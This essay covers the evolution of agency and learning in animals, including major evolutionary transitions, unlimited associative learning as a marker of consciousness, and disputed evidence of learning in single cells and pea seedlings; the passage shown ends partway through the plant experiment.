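# Did agency evolve in steps or gradually? Animal minds and what they suggest about trained AI

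## What it means for agency to evolve suddenly or gradually

Agency is a system's capacity to control its own behaviour in pursuit of goals, adjusting that behaviour to circumstances and results. People have agency and descend from single-celled organisms, so it must have appeared or grown during evolution. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether this happened suddenly or gradually. Some hold that agency arose in a few distinct transitions, such as the arrival of open-ended learning or of a new kind of brain. Gradualists hold that it built up through many small changes, and that many animals have had it only in part.

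Nervous systems rarely fossilise, so there is little direct evidence of how agency evolved. But better fossils would not end the dispute, because people set different thresholds for "agency" and mean different things by "sudden".

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a hard case for any threshold for agency. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. Receptors on its surface respond to sugar in the water, and a slower chemical change in those receptors gives the cell a memory of a few seconds. While the sugar concentration rises, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs in the right direction last longer and it drifts towards the food. It controls its movement, the movement tends towards an end, and it adjusts its behaviour according to the results of the last few seconds. Yet *E. coli* will also swim towards certain sugar-like molecules that it cannot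 digest. Natural selection set the target, and little that happens during a cell's life changes it.

A honeybee learns within a few visits which colour or scent goes with nectar, and it switches to another kind of flower when the nectar runs out. A chimpanzee fishing for termites picks a stem, strips off the leaves and may discard it for a better one, so it seems to choose the stem with the task in mind. People who agree on these facts can still disagree widely about when agency evolved. If feedback control is enough, agency is nearly as old as life. If an animal's own experience has to change what it does, the bee qualifies but a bacterium probably does not. If an animal must have an idea of the result before it acts, only the chimpanzee may qualify, and careful experiments would be needed to show that it does.

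### Four senses of "sudden"

A change that is sudden in geological time can take tens of thousands of years. Many rock layers combine that much time, so a trait that evolved over such a period can seem to appear between one layer and the next. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould built on this in their 1972 theory of punctuated equilibrium, which holds that species change little for long periods, then change quickly as small populations split off. The theory doesn't require large mutations.

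A much stronger claim is that a trait evolved in a single leap, with parents that lacked it producing offspring that had it. The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt defended such leaps in 1940, calling the offspring "hopeful monsters". Most biologists rejected the idea because a large random change to a working body usually damages it. Leaps do sometimes occur, however, and many plant species began with a doubling of the whole genome.

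People also call a change sudden when the states before and after it differ in kind, as sensing light differs from seeing a picture. Such a difference does not settle how long the change took. In the weak form of this claim, intermediates exist but the two states need different explanations, while in the strong form no intermediate is possible. Writers on the origin of mind do not always make clear which form they mean.

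Last, a change can alter a lineage's evolvability, the range of new traits it can realistically evolve from its current state. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, define a major transition by its effect on evolvability, and add that such a transition need not be sudden, inevitable or dramatic. It may not even immediately change what an animal can do.

### The eye as a test case

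The eye shows how much these senses of "sudden" and "gradual" can differ. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, modeled its evolution from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a protective layer above and dark pigment below. In their model, the patch sinks into a cup, the cup's opening narrows, and a lens forms as protein becomes denser in the opening. Every stage detects more spatial detail than the one before. The full sequence takes 1,829 steps, each a 1% change in a length, a width or a protein density, and together they compound to a change of about 80 million times.

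To convert steps into time, they assumed that selection shifts a feature by only 0.005% per generation. At that rate, a 1% step takes about 199 generations, and 1,829 such steps take about 364,000 generations. With one generation a year, which is reasonable for a small sea animal, that is what the paper's abstract calls "only a few hundred thousand years".

The Cambrian period, when many animals with good eyes first appear as fossils, lasted about 50 million years. On this estimate, a camera eye could evolve in under 1% of that time, which is sudden by geological standards. Yet no offspring along the way would look visibly different from its parents. Most people would still say that a flat patch and a lens eye differ in kind, since the patch only registers light while the lens eye forms an image. A focused image also makes it possible for the first time to hunt by sight and recognize shapes,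 so evolvability plausibly changes too, although the model does not cover that.

Nilsson and Pelger's estimate comes from a theoretical model, not the "simulation" of popular accounts, as *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out. It gives an upper limit only if selection constantly favours sharper vision, which we can't assume of any real population. A preliminary re-analysis in *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* supports the result but notes that the model may be limited because it treats only geometry. An eye also needs nerves to carry the signal and a brain to use it. Nilsson and Pelger show that tiny steps can add up quickly, but not how long real eyes took to evolve. Agency is even harder to model this way because it has no single quantity, like visual detail, by which to rank each step.

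### The animal family tree

The dispute over agency is largely about where particular abilities belong on the tree of life. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, put the span of evolution at roughly 3.5 billion years, and for most of that time every organism was a single cell. The table gives approximate dates for the branches that matter most. The dates from vertebrates down are rounded dates for early fossils.

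| Branch | Living members | Approximate origin |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | bacteria, amoebae, ciliates | 3.5 billion years ago |
| Animals | sponges, jellyfish, insects, apes | 613 to 593 million years ago, perhaps before 635 |
| Cnidarians | jellyfish, sea anemones, corals, hydra | middle of the Ediacaran period (635 to 539 million years ago) |
| Bilaterians | worms, insects, octopuses, vertebrates | later Ediacaran |
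| Arthropods | insects, spiders, crustaceans | about 550 million years ago |
| Vertebrates | fish, reptiles, birds, mammals | about 520 million years ago |
| Cephalopods | octopuses, squid, cuttlefish | about 500 million years ago |
| Mammals | mice, whales, monkeys | a little over 200 million years ago |
| Apes | gibbons, chimpanzees, humans | about 25 million years ago |

The earliest dates for animals come from molecular clocks, which convert genetic differences between living species into time, using fossils of known age to set the rate. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used this method to place the first animals early in the Ediacaran and the first bilaterians, animals with matching left and right sides, late in it. *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans* reports that the average range across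 those analyses for the first animals is 613 to 593 million years ago.

These dates are not secure, though the order of branching is much firmer. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, point out that chemical traces of fats in old rocks suggest animals existed before 635 million years ago, while the oldest fossils of animal bodies date from 574 million years ago. They show that molecular clock estimates depend heavily on the maximum ages researchers use to calibrate them.

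The Cambrian began about 539 million years ago, and Carlisle and colleagues find that many of the major animal body plans arose around then. By that time, the line leading to vertebrates had already split from the line leading to arthropods and molluscs, which include cephalopods. The last common ancestor of bees, octopuses and crows was probably a small wormlike creature. No living branch is an ancestor of another, so jellyfish have been evolving for as long as apes have.

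Distant species can evolve similar traits separately, which biologists call convergent evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera eyes, yet their common ancestor had at most simple light-sensitive organs. Traits inherited from a common ancestor are homologous, and traits that evolved separately in response to similar conditions are analogous. The philosopher Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, describes analogous traits as "forced solutions" to the same physical constraints. Convergence is common even for very large changes. The philosopher Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, cites a count of at least sixteen separate origins of multicellular bodies. Nervous systems may have evolved at least twice, according to Barron and colleagues.

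Suppose that bees, octopuses and crows all pass some test of flexible learning. They may have inherited the ability from their wormlike common ancestor, which would suggest one early origin. Or each line may have evolved it separately, which would suggest that a nervous system can reach it by several routes. Since the test result fits both explanations, researchers also have to check whether species on the branches in between have the ability, and whether it depends on the same mechanisms in each line.

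### Basic forms of learning

Agency includes adjusting to results, and learning is the best-studied way animals do this. Four basic forms of learning recur throughout the debate.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped single cell found in ponds, contracts when jolted, but less and less as the jolts are repeated. In sensitisation, a strong or painful stimulus makes an animal react more sharply afterwards, even to mild stimuli. A sea slug that has received an electric shock pulls in its gill more vigorously at a light touch. Neither habituation nor sensitisation involves learning that one thing goes with another.

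In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound came before food and began to salivate at the sound, though their behaviour had no effect on whether food arrived. In operant conditioning, the animal learns a link between its own action and what follows. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by working a catch, and over repeated trials the cats got out faster. Operant conditioning is closer to agency because the animal's own action matters, but it does not settle whether the animal is an agent. A rat may press a lever because it wants food, or merely because pressing has brought food before, and psychologists need further tests to tell the two apart.

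None of the four requires much of a brain. Barron and colleagues list habituation and sensitisation in hydra, jellyfish and sea anemones, and reports of associative learning (learning that links two things) in anemones, which have a net of nerves with no centre. Saberi, summarising work by the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, explains that single cells habituate by means of chemical records inside the cell, while animals with neurons do it by changing the connections between them. Because the same behaviour can come from such different mechanisms, finding habituation in both a pond ciliate and a snail is weak evidence that they inherited it from a common ancestor.

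### Major transitions

Much of the vocabulary of sudden change comes from a theory about the complexity of life in general. In 1995 the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that a few events had reshaped the way evolution works. They listed eight:

1. from free replicating molecules to protocells, the first simple compartments
2. from separate genes to chromosomes
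3. from RNA to DNA as the store of genetic information
4. from prokaryotes, simple cells such as bacteria, to eukaryotes, which have a nucleus
5. from asexual clones to sexual populations
6. from single-celled eukaryotes to multicellular organisms
7. from solitary individuals to colonies, such as those of ants
8. from primate societies to human societies with language

They gave two criteria. Under the first, a transition produces a new higher-level individual, so things that once reproduced alone can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, so they are very unlikely to live independently again. Under the second, a transition changes how living things store information and pass it on.

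Multicellular bodies fit the individuality criterion well. The change from RNA to DNA, the origin of sex and the origin of language fit only the information criterion, because none of them fused independent reproducers into a new one. Critics therefore complain that the list mixes two kinds of transition. In an essay with the same title as the 1995 book, Okasha would keep the individuality criterion and drop the genetic code, the RNA–DNA change, sex and language from the list. He thinks the idea of a change in how information is passed on is unclear, and that one explanation can cover all the transitions only if they resemble one another. Herron (2020) agrees in *What are the major transitions?* and would add neglected events that produce new individuals.

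West and colleagues' stricter definition requires that the parts depend on one another and that conflict among them be negligible. They conclude that human societies meet neither condition, so the definition excludes language, which was on the 1995 list.

In 2015 Szathmáry defended the double definition as a strength, arguing that new individuals often need new channels of information. A multicellular body works only if a dividing liver cell can pass on the fact that it is a liver cell, and an insect colony needs signals and social learning. That is a good reason to study the two kinds of change together, but it does not show that they are one kind. For language, the link to a new individual is itself in doubt.

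The choice of definition matters for agency. A new form of learning or a new brain layout does not merge independent reproducers, so under the strict definition no change in minds could count as a major transition. Saberi accepts this and treats cognitive transitions as a separate class with its own criteria. The two classes share an effect on evolvability, which chromosomes illustrate. Barron and colleagues note that linking genes together was probably useful at once, because it reduced conflict between genes and kept useful combinations in the same offspring. Only later did chromosomes make large networks of genes possible. Selection cannot act on future benefits, so this later benefit cannot explain why genes were first linked.

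The same reasoning creates a difficulty for anyone who names a single mental ability as the great transition. If the ability was useful from the start, ordinary selection explains it and the word "transition" adds little. If it was useful only for what it later made possible, its origin is unexplained. Barron and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at the wiring of nervous systems. A change in wiring might spread because it saves energy and later widen the range of abilities that can evolve. Animals just before and just after such a transition may therefore behave almost identically, so a behavioural test could miss it, and it would show only in what their descendants evolved.

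A major transition can itself be gradual. West and colleagues divide it into two steps, in which a cooperative group forms and then becomes a single organism, but they allow that the first step can blend into the second without a clear border. Some lineages stay in between. The cells of certain slime moulds, for example, live alone for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only when conditions turn harsh. Okasha warns against treating such cases as organisms on their way to something else, since partial cooperation may be a stable arrangement. The same caution applies to animals that seem to have partial agency. They show that an intermediate condition can survive, which counts against the strong claim that no intermediate is possible, but they don't show that the ancestors of bees or chimpanzees passed through that particular condition.

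## Unlimited associative learning as a marker of a transition

If a lineage can pass through a transition without any immediate change in behaviour, biologists need a later, observable sign that it has happened. Ginsburg and Jablonka have proposed one, an open-ended form of learning that they call unlimited associative learning (UAL). They describe it most fully in their 2019 book, *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*. They want to explain the origin of consciousness, meaning the capacity to have any experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain. But most of the abilities they describe are also used to control behaviour, so their account bears on agency whether or not they are right about consciousness.

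### Limited and unlimited learning

In limited associative learning, an animal links simple stimuli or actions to their results. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, give two examples. The sea slug *Aplysia californica* can strengthen or weaken existing links between stimuli that trigger its reflexes, but cannot give a value to a stimulus that meant nothing to it before. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can link single features to a reward, but no one has shown that it can learn about a combination of features as a unit.

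Learning about combinations greatly increases what there is to learn. Suppose an animal can distinguish ten colours, ten shapes and ten smells. If it learns only about single features, it has 30 things to learn about. If it can learn about any combination of one colour, one shape and one smell, it has 1,000, and the number multiplies again if it can link one combination to another. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020), a summary of the theory, uses "unlimited" to mean that no animal could form more than a small part of the possible links in its lifetime, not that learning is free of all constraint.

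They list five components of UAL, which imaginary experiments on a rat can illustrate. The rat receives a food pellet whenever a tone and a light come on together, but a mild shock when either comes on alone. If the rat simply added up the values of single features, it would learn to avoid the tone and the light, and it would avoid the pair even more because the two negative values would add together. To approach when both come on, it has to treat the pair as a stimulus in its own right, which is called learning about a compound stimulus. The stimuli must also be novel, so before training neither one triggered a reflex or had any link to food or shock.

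Next, the experimenters present a new smell before the tone and light, without giving any food. If the rat begins to approach the feeder at the smell alone, it has learned from a signal whose value it had learned earlier. This is second-order conditioning, and it allows an animal to build long chains of links. In trace conditioning, the pellet drops some seconds after the tone and light go off, so the rat has to connect the pellet with something no longer present. Finally, the experimenters make the pellets unpleasant, or swap the rules for reward and shock. A rat with the fifth component, easy revaluation, quickly changes its behavior.

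Researchers have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about novel compounds in rats, but in separate experiments. For revaluation, Birch and colleagues cite studies in which experimenters made a reward less attractive. They know of no direct test of second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli in any animal. So there is evidence that rats have each of the five abilities, but we can only infer that the abilities come as one package.

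In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues listed only compounds, novelty and second-order conditioning, and the 2020 version of the definition added the other two. Birch and colleagues argue that all five belong together because they depend on one another in natural conditions. An animal rarely sees a whole pattern at once, and may have to recognise a predator from a stripe and a rustle. To do so it must associate the part with the whole, and once the whole has a value, learning from the part amounts to second-order conditioning. To compare two patterns, an animal must hold one in memory while it examines the other, and the same memory helps it link events separated in time. A predator can also move into a good feeding place, so these abilities do not help for long unless the animal can revise the values it has learned.

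These reasons to expect the abilities to evolve together lead to testable predictions. A species with one of the abilities should be more likely to have the rest. Brain damage that impairs one should impair others, while perhaps sparing simpler learning. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so on this theory it should also impair second-order conditioning and learning about new compound stimuli.

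### Gánti's method

Ginsburg and Jablonka took the idea of a marker from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life. Biologists do not agree on what life is, but Gánti thought they could agree on a set of features sufficient for it. He listed eight: a boundary, metabolism, stability, stored information, regulation of the internal environment, growth, reproduction and death. He also designed a theoretical chemical system, the chemoton, in which three linked sets of reactions produce all eight. One runs the metabolism, one builds a membrane, and one handles information and regulation.

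Gánti then looked for a single capacity that no system could have without the whole set. He chose unlimited heredity, the capacity to form lineages that can vary in an open-ended way, as DNA makes possible. If researchers found unlimited heredity on another planet, they could work back to the simplest living system able to support it. Viruses have unlimited heredity, though many biologists do not count them as alive. Birch and colleagues answer that viruses can copy themselves only inside living hosts, so a world of viruses alone is impossible. The claim that unlimited heredity requires the whole set covers only the original way of achieving it, not later ways that depend on the original.

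For consciousness, the list also has eight items:

1. making information available across the brain
2. binding separate features into one object
3. selective attention
4. representing the world and one's own body
5. integrating information over time
6. evaluating things as good or bad
7. agency, together with having a body to act with
8. telling oneself apart from the rest of the world

Birch and colleagues argue that UAL plausibly requires at least a basic form of each. For example, an animal cannot learn about a compound stimulus without binding its features, and it cannot learn properly from its own actions unless it can tell which changes it caused.

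The argument is that UAL requires the eight capacities, and that these capacities are sufficient for consciousness in a living organism. Neither claim holds in reverse, so an animal without UAL may still be conscious. UAL shows that the transition is complete, but the transition may have ended long before UAL appeared. UAL therefore gives a latest date for the transition, not a threshold. Using UAL as a marker also does not imply that it caused the transition. Ginsburg and Jablonka do think that learning drove the transition, but that claim needs separate evidence.

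Babies illustrate why a lack of UAL is weak evidence against consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, hold that babies are conscious from birth because they already have the kind of active brain that evolved for UAL. They cannot yet show UAL because it takes a store of memories. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues called the capacities on the theory's list individually necessary for consciousness as well as jointly sufficient, so researchers could have ruled out consciousness in an animal that lacked any of them. The 2020 version of the theory claims only that they are jointly sufficient.

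The marker is also compatible with a gradual transition. In *The learning-consciousness connection* (2021), Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka compare the origin of life to a dimmer switch rather than an on/off switch, and suspect that consciousness originated in a similar way. Unlimited associative learning marks the end of such a process but doesn't show how long it took.

### Five transitions in learning

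UAL is the third of five transitions that Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, identify in the history of learning:

1. from learning in animals without neurons to learning in the first animals with them
2. to limited associative learning, with a more centralised nervous system and the first division of the brain into distinct parts
3. to unlimited associative learning, with a brain organised in levels and networks dedicated to memory and value
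4. to imagination, in animals that can plan and can learn by choosing among events that they only imagine
5. to human thought that uses symbols, and to cultural learning

On this account, a transition is a qualitative change in how a nervous system integrates, stores and uses information. There are grey areas around each transition, so the claimed difference is one of kind only in the weak sense that allows for intermediates.

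Jablonka and Ginsburg also give a shorter list of transitions, to life, consciousness and rationality, each of which brought new goals. The book's title alludes to this scheme, which goes back to Aristotle's distinction between nutritive, sensitive and rational souls. On their account, consciousness added the goals of satisfying felt needs and seeking whatever predicts that satisfaction, and humans added abstract values such as truth and beauty. This list may be more useful for a history of agency, since it classifies changes by what organisms pursue.

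### Why learning might change the brain

An animal that learns to use a new food or avoid a new predator changes the conditions under which selection acts on it. Any inherited difference that makes such learning faster or more reliable is then an advantage. Over many generations, part of what individuals once had to learn can become innate, a process called genetic accommodation. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that animals' preferences for certain prey and mates evolved partly in this way.

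Bronfman and colleagues describe what kind of brain UAL would need. In their model, an animal learns in proportion to its prediction error, λ − V, where λ is the reward it receives and V is the reward it expected. If a light already predicts food perfectly, V equals λ and the error is zero, so the animal learns nothing about a tone added to the light. For a novel compound, V cannot come from innate preferences alone. The brain needs one unit that assembles features into patterns and another that stores those patterns. It also needs a value system that accounts for the animal's present state, since water is worth more to a thirsty animal. Another unit represents possible movements and helps predict their effects on the senses. A central association unit exchanges signals with all of these.

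Selection for better learning would therefore favour layered brains with specialised networks for memory and value. Barron and colleagues propose a rival list of five transitions in the computational organisation of nervous systems, and they give the main role to gains in efficiency or robustness. Saberi thinks the two accounts can supplement each other because they explain different aspects of the same process.

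Ginsburg and Jablonka also suggest that learning helped drive the rapid diversification of animals in the Cambrian. Better learners would have been better at catching prey and escaping predators, and other species would have had to evolve in response. Birch and colleagues concede that no experiment can test this, but they think a related idea is testable. An animal that reacts to partial patterns will often mistake harmless things for dangerous ones, and the resulting stress harms it. If UAL created this problem, the gene networks behind learning should show signs that they evolved together with those behind stress responses and active forgetting.

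But learning may not have been the main advantage of these brains. In his commentary *Learning and the biology of consciousness*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts that the eight capacities are important but suggests a more limited role for UAL. He proposes that a fast-moving animal first benefited from distinguishing the effects of its own movements from outside events, which helped it act from moment to moment. Birch and colleagues reply that he could be right about the Cambrian. If he is, better control of action came first, and open-ended learning was one of its later uses.

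### Which animals, and when

Current evidence suggests that most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies) and the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) have UAL. Birch and colleagues present this as a conjecture drawn from studies of separate components. In bees, for example, the evidence on compound stimuli comes from vision and the evidence on second-order conditioning comes from smell. Jablonka and Ginsburg make a stronger claim in their 2025 statement, that researchers have found UAL in all the vertebrates tested.

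Sea slugs, nematodes and segmented worms appear to have only limited learning, but researchers have tested few species thoroughly. Bronfman and colleagues think some land snails may have UAL, because they show second-order conditioning and have relatively advanced smell memory. The evidence is more clearly negative for plants. A 2016 experiment reported associative learning in peas, but a later attempt to replicate it failed, and Birch and colleagues find no evidence that any plant has UAL. In keeping with their method, they do not claim that plants lack consciousness.

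Jablonka and Ginsburg date the transition by combining these findings with fossils of brains. They report that vertebrates and arthropods had brain structures able to support UAL during the Cambrian. Coleoid cephalopods appeared around 250 million years later, and Jablonka and Ginsburg attribute their rise to pressure from predatory fish. The dates depend on inferring function from structure, and an animal may have had the right brain structures without using them for UAL.

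On this account, UAL evolved either two or three times, depending on whether vertebrates and arthropods inherited it from a common ancestor. Some lineages probably lost it when their brains shrank or disappeared. If it evolved three times, it arose separately from simpler forms of learning in several kinds of nervous system, rather than in one sudden event.

### Consciousness and the human evidence

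Tests of whether UAL goes with consciousness have to begin with people, because only people can report what they experience. Birch and colleagues predict that people cannot use a stimulus for UAL if they do not consciously experience it, though they may still learn about it in simpler ways. One way to test this is masking, in which experimenters hide a picture from awareness by flashing it briefly and following it at once with another image. Another is to study people with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision in part of their visual field but can still respond to some things there.

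The best-known evidence concerns trace conditioning. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played sounds to volunteers who were watching a silent film, and one of the sounds came before a puff of air to the eye, which makes people blink. In the easier version, called delay conditioning, the sound continued until the puff arrived. In the trace version, the sound ended half a second or a second before the puff. Volunteers learned the delay version whether or not they had noticed that the sound predicted the puff, but only those who had noticed learned the trace version. Amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampal region learned the delay version but not the trace version.

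This fits the theory but is not quite the right test of it. All the volunteers could hear the sounds, but some were unaware of how the sound and the puff were related. The experiment therefore does not show that trace conditioning fails when nobody consciously hears the sound. It is also possible that people noticed the relation because they were learning it, and not the other way round.

Birch and colleagues cite other studies suggesting that people must consciously experience stimuli to learn from the results of their actions, or to learn quickly when the rules reverse. They call the evidence inconclusive but mostly supportive, and they know of no case in which anyone has shown the full set of UAL abilities unconsciously. In *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, his review of the 2019 book, Birch notes that people can learn a surprising amount from stimuli they do not consciously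 perceive, citing experiments on fear. Such results rule out simple conditioning as a marker but do not count against UAL.

Even if UAL and awareness always went together in people, critics could deny that the eight capacities are sufficient for consciousness. In *The Extra Ingredient*, Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal defend the view that a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. Birch and colleagues respond with a dilemma about someone who sees a blue sky but thinks they are seeing a red one. If the experience is blue, the extra thought seems to make no difference to it. If the experience is red, the thought determines it, so our experience should be no richer than our concepts, yet we can see far more shades than we have concepts for. Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers object that people have these capacities in a much fuller form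 than bees do, and that theorists disagree about how far the capacities can be simplified before consciousness disappears.

### Agency without the link to consciousness

Even if these critics are right and UAL shows nothing about experience, the first step of the argument still holds. An animal with UAL has to assemble patterns, hold them in memory, weigh them against its present needs and separate its own effects from other events. Masciari and Carruthers say that the project would be "worthy but dull" without a claim about phenomenal consciousness, but these capacities are the main interest for a history of agency.

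UAL would then mark a change in where an animal's goals come from. Natural selection fixed which molecules attract *E. coli*, but an animal with UAL can learn to seek things that had no value for its ancestors, and can use them as steps towards others. Bronfman and colleagues describe this as acquiring new goals and sub-goals during life. UAL greatly extends agency but does not seem to be its beginning, since animals with limited associative learning already adjust their behaviour to its results, and *E. coli* does so in a simpler way.

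UAL less clearly shows that an animal acts because it knows what its action will bring about. Jablonka and Ginsburg say that it does, using the account of goal-directed behaviour by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which an animal represents both the link between its action and the outcome, and the outcome as a goal. Of the five components, only revaluation comes close to requiring this. How close it comes depends on the test, because a rat that stops pressing a lever after several bad pellets may simply have learned a new response from them.

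### Objections to the marker

In *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, Irvine (2021) doubts that UAL gives independent support to the list of capacities behind it. Learning about compounds is an obvious test for binding, trace conditioning for integration over time, and reward learning for evaluation. A rat that passes all these tests has those capacities, but its success is not evidence that the list is right. For agency, embodiment and the distinction between self and other, Irvine thinks a better marker would be whether an animal represents itself acting in space and chooses its actions to reach a goal. Tests of associative learning are a poor way to measure how an animal controls a complex body while conditions change.

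Birch and colleagues reply to Irvine and similar critics that UAL already requires an animal to tell self-caused from other-caused stimuli, which gives it a kind of point of view. They don't want to require a three-dimensional map of space, because an animal that lived by smell and touch might be conscious without one. Their reply answers the complaint that UAL leaves out the self, but not Irvine's point about control, because knowing which sensations it has caused requires much less of an animal than choosing among actions to reach a goal. Irvine does not think her objection defeats the research programme, and she would accept several markers, each for a different group of capacities.

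Another objection is that the theory is neutral about how brains produce consciousness. *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness* argues that a neutral theory cannot distinguish a cluster of properties, which belong together for some underlying reason, from a "clutter", which is a mere assortment. It argues that such a theory also cannot settle important borderline cases, and it recommends returning to theories that commit to particular mechanisms.

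The 2021 reply by Birch and colleagues offers a possible answer, a minimal architecture in which the central association unit ties the listed capacities together. They say it closely resembles the global workspace, a central system that, according to one theory, combines information and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. But the more the case for a cluster depends on this design, the less neutral the theory is and the less it will appeal to people who reject workspace theories. The learning abilities are easier to assess than the full list of capacities, because researchers can use studies of brain damage and comparisons between species to test whether the five components go together, without relying on any theory of consciousness.

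The biologist Jon Mallatt supports the theory but wants it to make a stronger claim. Birch and colleagues report that he would not consider an animal a serious candidate for consciousness if it lacked integrated internal maps of the world and its own body. He also doubts that anyone can test the predictions about stress and forgetting. Birch and colleagues are more hopeful, thanks to modern methods of comparing genes, but they refuse to adopt a negative marker, one whose absence would count against consciousness, because they want a claim that people with different theories can accept. If the absence of UAL shows nothing, the marker can help date a transition by showing that it was complete by a certain branch of the family tree, but not that it was still incomplete on an earlier one.

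Birch and colleagues treat machines in the same way as viruses. People might design a system that has UAL but lacks most of the capacities on the list, and it would not be a counterexample because its learning would derive from that of its designers. Bronfman and colleagues likewise do not claim that UAL is sufficient for consciousness in artificial systems, and note that in animals hormones, immune signals and electrical fields in the body may all contribute. The biologist Michael Levin raises the case of engineered organisms, including hybrids of living cells and non-biological materials. Hybrids are harder to place because their cells are alive and have evolved, but people designed the whole. Birch and colleagues leave open what UAL would require in such a system, including whether it would need anything like a central nervous system.

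## Which animals show flexible learning

If the five components of UAL belong together, they should appear together on the animal family tree. Birch and colleagues allow for exceptions, because one component could occasionally evolve without the rest. But it would count against their view if the components were scattered across lineages, with some able to link events separated in time but not to learn about compound stimuli, and others the reverse.

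Testing the prediction requires species that fail as well as species that pass. To be informative, a test must give the animal a fair chance to succeed and rule out simpler explanations for a pass. The most common of these is sensitisation, in which the shock or meal itself makes the animal more responsive. Careful experimenters therefore give a second group the same stimuli at unrelated times. If both groups change by the same amount, neither has learned that one event predicts the other.

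### Single cells and plants

Habituation in *Stentor* is well established, and in 1969 David Wood showed that the cells habituate faster the second time. In recordings of 100 cells tapped once a minute for an hour, the typical cell's chance of contracting fell by half after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest the cells had partly recovered, but they then needed about a third fewer taps to reach that point again.

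In 2023 Rajan, Makushok and colleagues found that individual cells of *Stentor coeruleus* habituate abruptly. A cell tapped every minute switches almost at once from usually contracting to usually ignoring the tap. Different cells switch at different times, so the group's average response declines smoothly. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein synthesis speed up habituation in *Stentor*, the opposite of their effect in animals. This makes it less likely that animals inherited their way of habituating from such cells.

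Whether single cells can learn associations is much more controversial. In the early 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber trained *Paramecium aurelia*, a swimming cell that eats bacteria, to gather on a wire. She dipped the wire into the culture for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria before every third trial. When she then dipped a clean wire, more of the trained cells clung to it than before training. Untrained cells and cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such increase.

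Gelber's critic Donald Jensen thought that the bacteria might simply have made the cells more inclined to cling to whatever they touched. Her two comparison groups do not rule this out, since neither received the extra bacteria. The right comparison would be a group that received the same bacteria away from the wire. Two of Gelber's findings are hard to explain this way. The cells did not approach the wire in the dark, and they remembered for three hours after training with long pauses but not after the same training without the pauses.

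The advantage of spaced training also appears in bees and people, so Gelber took it as a sign that cells and animals learn in similar ways. But the advantage may be a very general property of cell chemistry. *Training Ecosystems* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which human cells from outside the nervous system showed the same effect.

In 1979 Hennessey and colleagues exposed cells to a tone followed by an electric shock. According to Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?*, the cells then reacted to the tone alone for at least 24 hours, lost the reaction when the tone repeatedly came without a shock, and regained it with new training. They also seemed to distinguish a 300-hertz tone from a 500-hertz one. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) accepts that sensitisation cannot explain these results. But other experiments with shock or heat found no learning, and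 changes in the water's chemistry may explain some of the successes.

In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman and colleagues (2021) call the evidence "equivocal" but think that biologists dismissed this research too readily. Their best example is *Stentor roeseli*. In 1906, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that it tries a series of different ways to avoid an irritant. A failed replication in 1967 discredited his account, but the experimenters had used another species. In 2019, researchers tested the right species and confirmed what Jennings had seen.

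The newest claim of learning in a single cell comes from the cognitive neuroscientist Samuel Gershman and three co-authors. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the team gave a few dozen *Stentor coeruleus* cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, repeating the pair every 45 seconds. After about ten pairings the cells contracted at the weak tap, but this response faded with further trials. The result is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Strong taps could produce the same pattern without any learned link, by making cells more sensitive until habituation reduces the response. The claim therefore depends on how cells behave when the two taps come at unrelated times.

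Even if the finding holds up, it would show limited learning, because the weak tap already made some cells contract and so was not a novel stimulus.

The dispute over plants concerns a single experiment. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes for three days. During training, a fan blew before a light came on, from the same arm as the light for some plants and from the opposite arm for others. When the seedlings reached the fork, the fan without the light influenced which arm they grew into. It had no such effect on untrained plants.

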